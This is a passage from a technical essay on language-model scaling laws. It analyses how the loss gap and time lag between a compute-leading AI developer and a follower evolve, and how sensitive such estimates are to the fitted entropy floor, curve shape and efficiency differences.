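E cancels in the subtraction, so the height of the loss floor that both developers approach has no direct effect on the gap. Changing E while K and γ stay the same would change only the full losses in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence roughly as models coming ever closer to the fixed distribution of human text. This description is fair, because coming closer to that distribution means having less reducible loss.

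The 2020 power law confirms this, since it has no floor at all. Kaplan and colleagues fitted L = (C_c/C)^0.050, with C_c at 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. For r = 10, this gives:

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Absolute loss gap | Ratio of full losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.665 | 1.484 | 0.181 | 0.89 |
| 10^25 | 1.484 | 1.322 | 0.161 | 0.89 |
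| 10^26 | 1.322 | 1.179 | 0.144 | 0.89 |
| 10^27 | 1.179 | 1.050 | 0.128 | 0.89 |

The gap shrinks here too, by about 11% per row, compared with 34% under the refit. These losses all lie below the 1.7 nats that Kaplan's team suggested as a rough estimate of the entropy of language, so they aren't forecasts. Their level also can't be compared with that of the Chinchilla losses, which come from different text and a different tokeniser. They show that a gap can shrink towards zero even if the loss has no positive floor. The staircase argument still applies because the loss can't fall below zero.

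The gap would stay constant if the loss followed a logarithmic curve, a − b ln C, instead of a power law. Every tenfold increase in compute would then lower the loss by the same number of nats, and a leader with r times the compute would always be b ln r ahead. Such a formula can describe a limited range, but it eventually gives a negative loss, which is impossible.

The floor matters indirectly, because fits that include one have a higher γ, which makes the gap shrink by 34% per row instead of 11%.

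The measure that depends directly on the floor is the ratio of the full losses. Without a floor, all the loss is reducible, and this ratio equals the constant r^(−γ). With a floor it is

L_leader / L_follower = (E + r^(−γ) × K × C^(−γ)) / (E + K × C^(−γ))

and tends to 1, because E makes up more and more of both the numerator and the denominator. Kaplan's team described a thought experiment that makes the effect visible. Append a random string of tokens to every test passage, and each model's average loss rises by the same constant, since nobody can predict random tokens. If the noise adds 1 nat to each loss in the first row of the refit table, the ratio of full losses moves from 0.976 to 0.984. The models are no different, and neither the gap nor the reducible-loss ratio moves.

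The measures below compare a leader with a follower when the leader has ten times as much compute. Each ratio is the leader's value divided by the follower's, given first for a follower at 10^24 FLOP and then for one at 10^27 FLOP.

| Measure | No floor (Kaplan and colleagues) | With a floor (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss gap | tends to 0 (0.181, 0.128) | tends to 0 (0.048, 0.014) |
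| Reducible-loss ratio | constant at 0.89 | constant at 0.66 |
| Ratio of full losses | constant at 0.89 | tends to 1 (0.976, 0.992) |
| Ratio of perplexities | tends to 1 (0.83, 0.88) | tends to 1 (0.95, 0.99) |

The perplexity ratio is e raised to minus the gap, so it depends only on the gap. A claim that one model's loss is 2% lower than another's uses the ratio of their full losses. If the loss formula includes a floor, that percentage shrinks as compute grows, even if the leader keeps the same compute ratio.

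### The lag in years stays constant

A lead can also be a length of time. Suppose both developers multiply their training compute by g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present compute after τ years, where g^τ = r, so

τ = ln r / ln g

This formula does not contain E, K or γ. The follower repeats the leader's path τ years later, so the lag is the same for loss and for anything else that depends only on compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 17 months for as long as r and g stay constant.

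Meanwhile, the loss gap shrinks toward zero. Each year it is multiplied by g^(−γ), which is 0.75 for g = 5 and the refitted γ. This happens even though the time lag τ stays at 17 months, because the gap equals the leader's improvement in loss over the last τ years, and that improvement is smaller in each successive 17-month period.

Other growth rates give other lags:

| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Lag for r = 10 (years) | Time for the loss gap to halve (years) |
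|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training compute of frontier language models | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4× | OpenAI's total computing power | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3× | The world's stock of AI compute in 2025 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.49× | AI chip performance per dollar | 5.8 | 9.7 |

The figures for OpenAI and the world's stock come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the other three come from the dashboard. The last row assumes that developers stop raising their budgets and gain only from better chips. A tenfold disadvantage would then be a lag of almost six years. Slower growth lengthens the lag and makes the loss gap close more slowly. The gap always shrinks by 34% in the time the follower takes to reach the leader's present position, whether that takes one year or six.

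Growth could slow for several reasons. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, and after that they could grow little faster than chip production. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a small cluster almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035. The more recent *Trends in AI* still gives the 5× rate for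 training runs, though as an average since 2020.

When compute growth changes, the follower's lag depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. Suppose both developers' compute grows by 5× a year and then slows to 2.5× a year, while the compute ratio r stays at 10. On the day of the change, the follower has the compute that the leader had 1.4 years earlier, but it will need another 2.5 years to reach the leader's current compute. The backward-looking lag then rises gradually, reaching 2.5 years after 2.5 years of slower growth. Until then, a lag estimated from past releases would be too short as a forecast.

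When compute doesn't grow exponentially, the lag can increase indefinitely. Lu considers a developer with constant yearly resources and no gains in efficiency, whose cumulative compute rises linearly, reaching C_0 × (1 + t) after t years. If the leader always has ten times as much, the follower reaches the leader's year-t total after a further 9 × (1 + t) years. The lag is nine years at the start and 18 a year later. The loss gap still tends to zero, though very slowly. If both developers' cumulative compute stopped growing, the follower would never catch up and the loss gap would stay constant.

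*Trends in AI* and the two essays concern compute, but a slowdown may also lengthen the lag on direct measures of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of tasks that models can complete. It assumes that spending on compute also drives better algorithms, and derives that growth in this length must be proportional to growth in compute.

### When the compute ratio keeps growing

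Gundlach and colleagues model a different pair of developers, who both start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The follower keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so the compute ratio r begins at 1 and grows without limit.

The model uses three annual growth factors. Computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year as hardware improves (g_h), and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective (g_alg). Both developers benefit fully from these two improvements, so even the follower's effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor of 3.92 per year. The third factor, growth in the leader's investment (g_i), is 3.57, which is the historical growth of training compute, about 5× a year from 2010 to 2022, divided by the hardware factor. The leader's effective compute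 therefore grows 14-fold per year.

They use the original Chinchilla fit in rounded form, L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). With C_0 for the initial compute and the notation used above, the gap after t years is

L_follower − L_leader = K × (g_alg × g_h)^(−γt) × C_0^(−γ) − K × (g_alg × g_h × g_i)^(−γt) × C_0^(−γ)

Putting in their numbers gives this path:

| Year | Compute ratio r | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Absolute loss gap | Reducible-loss ratio |
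|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 0.14 |

The gap rises from zero, peaks and then declines. It rises as long as the leader's loss is falling faster than the follower's. At first it is, because the two have the same reducible loss and the leader's effective compute grows faster. Later the leader has so little reducible loss left that even its faster growth removes less than the follower removes. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

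t_peak = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (γ × ln g_i)

With γ = 0.155, the peak comes at 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.273), or 3.3 years. The starting budget affects the peak's height but not its timing, because the budget doesn't appear in the formula. A smaller exponent delays the peak. For the Kaplan exponent of 0.057, Gundlach's team report about 10 years, though their formula gives 9.1. For the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan's team recommended for predictions, the formula gives 10.3 years.

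Time in the formula starts when the follower's budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for an estimated $25,000 to $50,000. With the Chinchilla exponent, the formula predicts that the frontier's advantage over models trained on that budget peaks in the early to mid-2020s.

Fogelson and colleagues describe the gap in loss as a difference of two decaying exponentials that quickly approaches zero after a one-time peak. With these parameters, though, the gap in year 10 is still more than 40% of its maximum. Over the same ten years, the reducible-loss ratio falls from 1 to 0.14 and keeps falling, so on that measure the leader pulls further ahead throughout. The follower's lag in time also grows, because it needs 1.93 years of growth to match each year of the leader's. It reaches the leader's year-10 loss after 19.3 years.

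Because the follower's budget stays constant, this comparison poorly represents two rivals with a fixed compute ratio. By year 10, the leader is spending about $340 million per model, while the follower is still spending $1,000. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be spending about $34 million, and its loss gap would be 0.006 nats instead of 0.088. The gap also would not have widened at first, because with a fixed ratio it is largest at the start. Gundlach's team makes the further inference that capabilities converge as the loss gap shrinks.

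The follower catches up in the model only because its effective compute keeps growing. Without shared progress in hardware and algorithms, it would stay at a reducible loss of 0.850, and the gap would rise towards 0.850 as the leader approached the floor. The team found that the gap changes little if the leader's investment growth slows or stops after five years. If that growth stops while hardware and algorithms continue to improve, r stays at 580 from then on and the fixed-ratio formula applies. The gap in year 10 would then be 0.064 nats instead of 0.088, although the leader would have only 1/580 of the compute that continued spending growth would have given it.

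## How well is the entropy floor known, and what happens if it is wrong?

The reducible-loss ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of the entropy floor E, which researchers extrapolate from models whose losses are all above it. Three fits to the Chinchilla data put E at 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89 nats per token. This spread of 0.2 nats is larger than the reducible loss of 0.143 nats that the refitted formula predicts at 10^24 FLOP.

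### Why the floor is hard to estimate

An experiment covers a limited range of compute. Let C₀ be the middle of that range, R₀ the reducible loss there, and x = ln(C/C₀). Near the middle, the formula E + K × C^(−γ) expands to

L = (E + R₀) − γR₀ x + ½ γ²R₀ x² − …

The losses reveal the height of the curve in the middle, its slope s = γR₀ and its curvature c = γ²R₀. Solving for the unknowns gives

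γ = c/s

R₀ = s²/c

and E is the height minus R₀. Height and slope are easy to measure. The curvature is a slight bend in a noisy set of points, and both γ and E depend on it.

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the loss at 10^20 FLOP is 2.55 nats, of which 0.74 are reducible. Suppose another fit understates the curvature there by 15%. Its estimate of the reducible part would be 0.87 nats, the floor E would fall from 1.82 to 1.69, and the exponent γ would fall from 0.178 to 0.152. The two curves stay within 0.02 nats of each other from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the range of the fixed budgets in the Chinchilla paper. By 10^27 FLOP they are almost 0.1 nats apart, more than six times the loss gap that a tenfold compute lead would produce there.

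Lowering the floor E reduces the fitted exponent. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) found this for every exponent it fitted to models trained on text and images, using six data points per system over about a tenfold range of compute. The difference between the two systems' exponents was less sensitive, staying at 0.077 to 0.078 when the shared floor was moved by up to 10% either way.

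A fit can produce a floor where none exists. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted a power law plus a constant to simulated error curves that fall to zero. The fitted constant made up from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve. Ignatov studies the error rates of published models rather than loss per token, but the formula is the same.

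### The Chinchilla replication

Besiroglu and colleagues changed the best-known estimate of E by 0.12 nats without any new training runs. They read losses from the colours of the dots in a Chinchilla chart and refitted them. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some of those five had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. The table shows the fits with and without the five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

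| Fit | E | α | β | γ | Reducible-loss ratio for r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 0.70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 (0.03) | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.178 | 0.66 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 (0.04) | 0.345 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) | 0.196 | 0.64 |

The model-size exponent α hardly changed, while the data exponent β, the floor E and γ rose together. The first change in E, from 1.693 to 1.817, is about four standard errors. The second change comes from five of the 245 runs and equals half the reducible loss predicted at 10^24 FLOP.

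The original fitting program stopped early, which also hid how uncertain the fit was. To get confidence intervals, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, but the program barely moved from its starting values each time. They therefore reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

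Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested whether errors in reading the colours had widened the new interval. They decoded 115 runs from a different chart, which shows the loss as a position instead of a colour. Their interval for the same exponent was about 0.045 wide, over forty times the original width and close to that of Besiroglu and colleagues. They did not report a new value for E.

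### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The standard error of 0.03 measures how much E varies with the sample of runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much two fits to the same runs can differ when both describe the runs about equally well.

The usual fitting program starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. It can't guarantee that this is the best possible fit, and it discards fits that are almost as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, which divides the space of possible parameter values into boxes. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss of every run. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest losses that any fit inside it can predict for each run. If even the most favourable predictions in that range miss the data by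 more than the best fit found so far, the program discards the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the smaller ones. With a looser threshold, the same search can collect every fit whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested an artificial curve with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.21, and found that the acceptable parameter values formed a long, curved band. They had set a very loose tolerance, about 90 times the minimum fitting error, to make the band visible, so its length isn't a realistic error bar. In a second artificial example with a tight tolerance, they generated ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP with 2% noise and found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest training budget, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

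They then applied the standard procedure to four real sets of 81 to 149 runs, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3, and looked for other fits to each set that were at least as good. At 300 times the largest budget, the compute needed for a target loss differed between such fits by factors of 14 to 146, all larger than a tenfold lead.

Some of that spread would disappear with better fitting, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But the search for extreme fits on the real data was not exhaustive, so the true range for fits of that quality could be wider. Finding guaranteed limits for the five-parameter formula at such tight tolerances would have taken too much computation.

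For two developers on the same curve, this ambiguity affects the reducible-loss ratio through γ, but not the follower's lag in years.

### A wrong floor can look like convergence

Let δ be the true floor minus the floor that an analyst assumes. Subtracting the assumed floor from both losses gives an apparent ratio of

(R_leader + δ) / (R_follower + δ)

If the assumed floor is too low, δ is positive. As both reducible losses shrink, δ dominates the top and bottom of the fraction, and the ratio moves towards 1. The next table uses losses calculated from the refitted Chinchilla formula, with E = 1.817, and recalculates the ratio with other assumed floors. The leader always has ten times the follower's compute, so the true ratio stays at 0.66.

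| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Absolute loss gap | Apparent ratio, E = 1.69 | Apparent ratio, E = 1.787 | Apparent ratio, E = 1.847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.048 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 10^25 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 10^26 | 0.021 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 10^27 | 0.014 | 0.92 | 0.80 | below zero |

In this scenario, using the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 makes the ratio rise from 0.82 to 0.89 as the follower goes from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the follower is catching up in relative terms. Calculating γ from the same two ratios gives 0.085 and then 0.051, so someone might also wrongly conclude that scaling is slowing down.

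The last two columns use floors one standard error below and above the true value, which is enough to reverse the apparent trend. With the higher floor, the leader seems to pull further ahead until its loss eventually drops below the supposed minimum, which shows that the floor is too high. A floor that is too low can't be detected this way, because no model's loss can reach it.

The gap in the second column does not depend on the assumed floor. A forecast of the gap is less secure because it needs K and γ, which come from the same fit as E.

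Measured losses of real models show the same sensitivity. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) fitted a common floor to 28 sets of models from five families. It used web pages from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. The best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, but floors from 0.260 to 0.352 also fitted acceptably. The paper lowered the top of that range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss.

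On the same pages, another base model, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.340. The two models' losses differ by 0.0065 nats per byte. The ratio of their reducible losses is 0.72 with the best estimate of the floor, 0.92 with the lowest acceptable floor, and zero with the highest.

### The floor belongs to a particular text

Entropy floors of 0.317 nats per byte and 1.82 nats per token can both be correct, because they are in different units and describe different text. A token of English usually covers four or five characters. Converting to nats per byte removes the tokeniser's effect on the units, but different texts still have different entropies.

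Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested several models on both the recent pages and C4, a collection of web text from 2019. GLM-4.5-Base had a lower loss than Qwen2.5-72B on each collection. But Qwen's loss on the recent pages (0.395) was lower than GLM's on C4 (0.417), so comparing those two numbers would wrongly rank Qwen ahead. Subtracting the same floor from both losses wouldn't correct the ranking, because the two collections don't share a floor.

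For C4, one part of the paper uses an earlier estimate of the floor, 0.437 nats per byte, and GLM-4.5-Base's loss is already below it. Either the estimate was too high or the model's training data included some of the test text, since memorising a passage can take the loss below the entropy.

The floor also falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss per character of four models at different context lengths. Claude Shannon had interpreted his experiments with human guessers as showing a plateau at around 100 characters. On web text from C4, the models' losses were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, while their losses on poetry seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues note that the web-text result is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character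 goes to zero as the context grows without limit. Majumdar, by contrast, distinguishes uncertainty that more context could resolve from uncertainty about subjective choices, which no context removes.

If the loss keeps falling with context, each context length has its own floor, so "the entropy of English" is not a single number. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* goes further and says the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true model generates the text.

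### Plateaus above the entropy

A loss curve can also flatten because of the model. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) fitted the training curves of eight Pythia models and reported a different positive floor for each, with lower floors for larger models. At most one of those floors could be the entropy of the text.

Growing the model removes this kind of plateau, but other limits can remain at any size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports E = 2.80 for transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, and making such a network wider can't give it a longer context. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) similarly derives in theory that the constant in an architecture's scaling law may be higher if the architecture can't express some of the tasks involved in predicting text.

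Training data can have the same effect. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) treats the minimum loss on a test set as depending on the training set too, since a model trained on unlimited web pages may still predict computer code badly. These minimum losses are also hard to estimate. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) uses estimates of them to predict losses across datasets, and says its fits probably fail beyond about 20 times the original scale because of errors in those estimates.

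This changes the result for a fixed compute ratio. If the two developers use different architectures or data, their curves can level off at different heights, and the gap becomes

L_follower − L_leader = (E_follower − E_leader) + (R_follower − R_leader)

where each R is now the distance to that developer's own plateau. The second bracket still shrinks to zero, but the first doesn't. A difference of 0.02 nats between the plateaus would already outweigh the 0.014 nats that a tenfold compute lead is worth when the follower has 10^27 FLOP. If both developers share a plateau above the entropy, the gap does close, and the constant to subtract when calculating the ratio is the plateau. Part of what the formula calls irreducible would then be removable by a better architecture or better data.

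### Broken power laws

All of this assumes that the reducible loss follows a single power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve whose exponent can change. With one break, at compute d, it reads

L = E + K × C^(−γ₁) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−f(γ₂ − γ₁))

Far below d the exponent is γ₁, far above it the exponent is γ₂, and f sets how gradual the change is.

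The reducible-loss ratio is r^(−γ₁) when both developers are well below the break and r^(−γ₂) when both are well above it. With r = 10 and an exponent that drops sharply from 0.178 to 0.10 at the break, the ratio would rise from 0.66 to 0.79 while the follower's compute grew tenfold, and then stay at 0.79.

A break in the other direction can widen the absolute gap for a while. Suppose the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.178 and the reducible loss at the break is R_d. When the leader reaches the break, the follower's loss is 0.26 × R_d higher than the leader's. By the time the follower reaches it, the gap is 0.34 × R_d. The gap has grown by 30% at a constant compute ratio, and it then resumes shrinking.

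Caballero and colleagues compared how well several formulas, fitted to results at smaller scales, predicted results at larger ones. Their own formula predicted best on 75% of the language tasks, against 5% for a power law plus a constant. But many of those tasks measure performance on specific problems, and according to the paper, test loss itself typically but not always follows a power law. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that many curves also begin with a flat stretch near the initial performance, which a simple power law cannot reproduce. This matters less for developers who are already far past that stretch.

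*On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the Chinchilla runs with the standard formula and with two methods that don't assume a particular shape, a neural network and another regression method. Both had about half the formula's error on runs left out of the fit. The neural network's compute-optimal curve had an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178, which would raise the ratio for a tenfold lead only from 0.66 to 0.69.

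The curve's shape matters most in extrapolation. The ten artificial points behind the 74.6-fold disagreement came from a broken power law with no floor, whose exponent was 0.47 up to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the true curve reaches a loss of 0.045, but Mlodozeniec and Frei found that every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. A power law plus a constant can flatten on a log-log chart only by approaching a positive floor, so the fits accounted for the change of slope with a floor that the true curve doesn't have.

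## Does a fixed ratio of raw compute stay fixed in the formula?

In r^(−γ), r is the ratio of the two developers' pretraining compute, and the formula applies if both use the same methods and have as much text as they want. A tenfold lead in chips can have a larger or smaller effect than r = 10 implies, because one developer may have better methods, both may run out of text, and both spend part of their compute on things other than next-token training. A constant difference in methods changes the reducible-loss ratio to a new constant, and a shortage of text pushes it towards 1.

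### Better methods on one side

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as raw training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain, the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability. Software here includes training data as well as algorithms. If the leader's methods are m times as efficient as the follower's, the ratio that belongs in the formula is rm. If the follower's are m times as efficient, it is r/m. With r = 10 and the refitted Chinchilla coefficients:

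| More efficient developer | Effective compute ratio | Reducible-loss ratio | Gap, follower at 10^24 FLOP | Gap, follower at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, 10 times | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower, 3 times | 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.66 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Leader, 3 times | 30 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| Leader, 10 times | 100 | 0.44 | 0.080 | 0.023 |

Apart from the first row, where there is no gap, the gap still falls by 34% each time both developers' compute grows tenfold.

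A constant m is plausible if the follower learns of new methods after a fixed delay. If methods improve by a factor of a per year and the delay is d years, then m = a^d. Epoch AI's best guess for a is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A six-month delay would make m about 3.2 (1.4 to 7.1) and turn a tenfold lead into a 32-fold one. These inputs are shaky, since the published pretraining estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1 to 300 per year.

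A follower can benefit from copying the leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A follower that distils the leader's models can look very efficient, though the leader supplied part of the compute behind its results.

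Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much efficiency varies. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each score to log-odds and regressed it on the logarithm of compute, the period of release and the developer. The remainder was specific to each model. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so an effect of size δ on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79).

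Compute explained most of the performance of frontier models. Its share of the fitted score was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues summarise this share as 80–90%. Between the two models, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. Scaling added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer differences 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. The compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, but the pattern held when those models were excluded.

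Below the frontier, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers. Even after accounting for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Taken literally, that difference is enough to reverse a tenfold lead in raw compute, because the less efficient leader would have only about 0.24 times (10/41) as much effective compute as its rival.

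The figure of 41 doesn't belong in the loss formula, though. It comes from a benchmark, and a model fine-tuned for that kind of question counts as efficient even if it predicts text no better. It also describes the spread between individual models, whereas a follower would need to beat the leader by that margin repeatedly. The developer effects are closer to what m means. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as small developers, Alibaba's Qwen 7 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But one standard error on OpenAI's effect is a factor of about 7.5 in either direction, so the estimates are too imprecise to show whether m favours the American or the Chinese developers.

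Much of m may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, using the newer collections had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and using the newer recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Because the training data differed, they compared the models' scores on ten easy benchmarks instead of their losses. They suspect that filtering out low-quality text helps large models less, because those models have spare capacity for it.

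### Methods that help more at larger scale

The table above assumes that m is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that a method multiplies compute by b × C^s, where b and s are constants, and that both developers use it. Their effective compute is then b × C^(1+s) for the follower and b × (rC)^(1+s) for the leader, and the ratio is

(rC)^(1+s) / C^(1+s) = r^(1+s)

The effective ratio is still fixed, though it is larger than r if s is positive. The reducible-loss ratio becomes r^(−γ(1+s)), and the absolute gap shrinks faster than before.

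The transformer is a method of this kind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, measured above a floor of 1.9 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5 nats, it needed 29 times as much. With the paper's transformer exponent of 0.093, these two results imply an LSTM exponent of about 0.067 and an s of about 0.4. A tenfold compute lead would then give a reducible-loss ratio of 0.86 between two developers of LSTMs and 0.81 between two developers of transformers.

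Today's rivals all use transformers, so a γ fitted to transformers already includes this gain. Raising r to the power 1 + s would count the gain twice. The correction is for methods that the fit doesn't cover.

Other gains grow with scale without being a power of compute. If a method multiplies compute by f(C), the effective ratio is r × f(rC)/f(C), which generally changes as C grows. For example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from the 2020 advice on dividing compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla advice gained almost nothing at the scales tested in 2020 but a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They estimate that this switch and the move to transformers account for 88% of the logarithm of a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain may have been only 20-fold, and they conclude that larger developers have benefited more from algorithmic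 progress. The frontier figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the transformers had at most 29 million parameters.

A more current case is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models to measure how much more compute an ordinary, dense model needs to reach the same loss. That factor grew as a power of compute. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, they predicted a factor above 7 at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a similar model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and it reached a lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Their fit gives an s of about 0.1 if its logarithm of compute is base ten, an assumption that comes close to reproducing the predicted factor.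 A tenfold compute lead is then equivalent to a 13-fold lead in the formula, and the reducible-loss ratio falls only from 0.66 to 0.64.

The size of s is uncertain even here, and s can be negative. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain from mixture-of-experts at just 10^20 FLOP. It also cites evidence that filtering the training data helps less as compute grows, in which case better filtering would shrink the effective ratio below r.

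Scale dependence also affects how to interpret a company's efficiency claims. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure efficiency gains by how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In Davidson's invented example, the new model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, a 3.3-fold gain. At last year's budget of 10^25, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. That difference is small for Davidson's question, which is whether AI could speed up its own development with a fixed stock of chips. It is bigger for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The two invented gains imply an s of 0.26, which leaves the follower about a 1.8-fold gain.

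If only the leader has a method whose gain grows with scale, the reducible-loss ratio doesn't stay fixed. The effective compute ratio is r × b × (rC)^s, which grows without limit, so the reducible-loss ratio falls towards zero. With s = 0.1 it falls slowly, by about 4% for each tenfold increase in compute. The absolute gap still closes, because it can't exceed the follower's reducible loss, which is also shrinking. The leader may not remain the only one with the method. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows, because even a clumsy version then clearly beats the old approach. A follower whose compute is growing would find them too, though later.

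### Running out of text

Compute-optimal training needs more text as compute grows. Suppose both developers can get the same D_max tokens and no more, and use each token once. All further compute then goes into a larger model, with N = C/(6D_max), and the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + F + A × (6D_max/C)^α, where F = B/D_max^β

F doesn't depend on compute and is the same for both developers, so it acts as an extra floor. Write P for the last term at the follower's compute. Then

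R_leader / R_follower = (F + r^(−α) × P) / (F + P)

L_follower − L_leader = P × (1 − r^(−α))

As compute grows, P goes to zero, so the ratio goes to F/F, or 1, and the gap goes to zero. P falls with the exponent α, about 0.35 in the refit, so each tenfold increase in compute now shrinks the gap by 55% instead of 34%.

Take a stock of ten trillion tokens as an illustration. With the refitted coefficients, F is 0.037 nats, and a compute-optimal run uses up the whole stock at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The leader again has ten times the follower's compute:

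| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Gap, unlimited text | Gap, ten trillion tokens | Reducible-loss ratio, unlimited text | Reducible-loss ratio, ten trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 10^27 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
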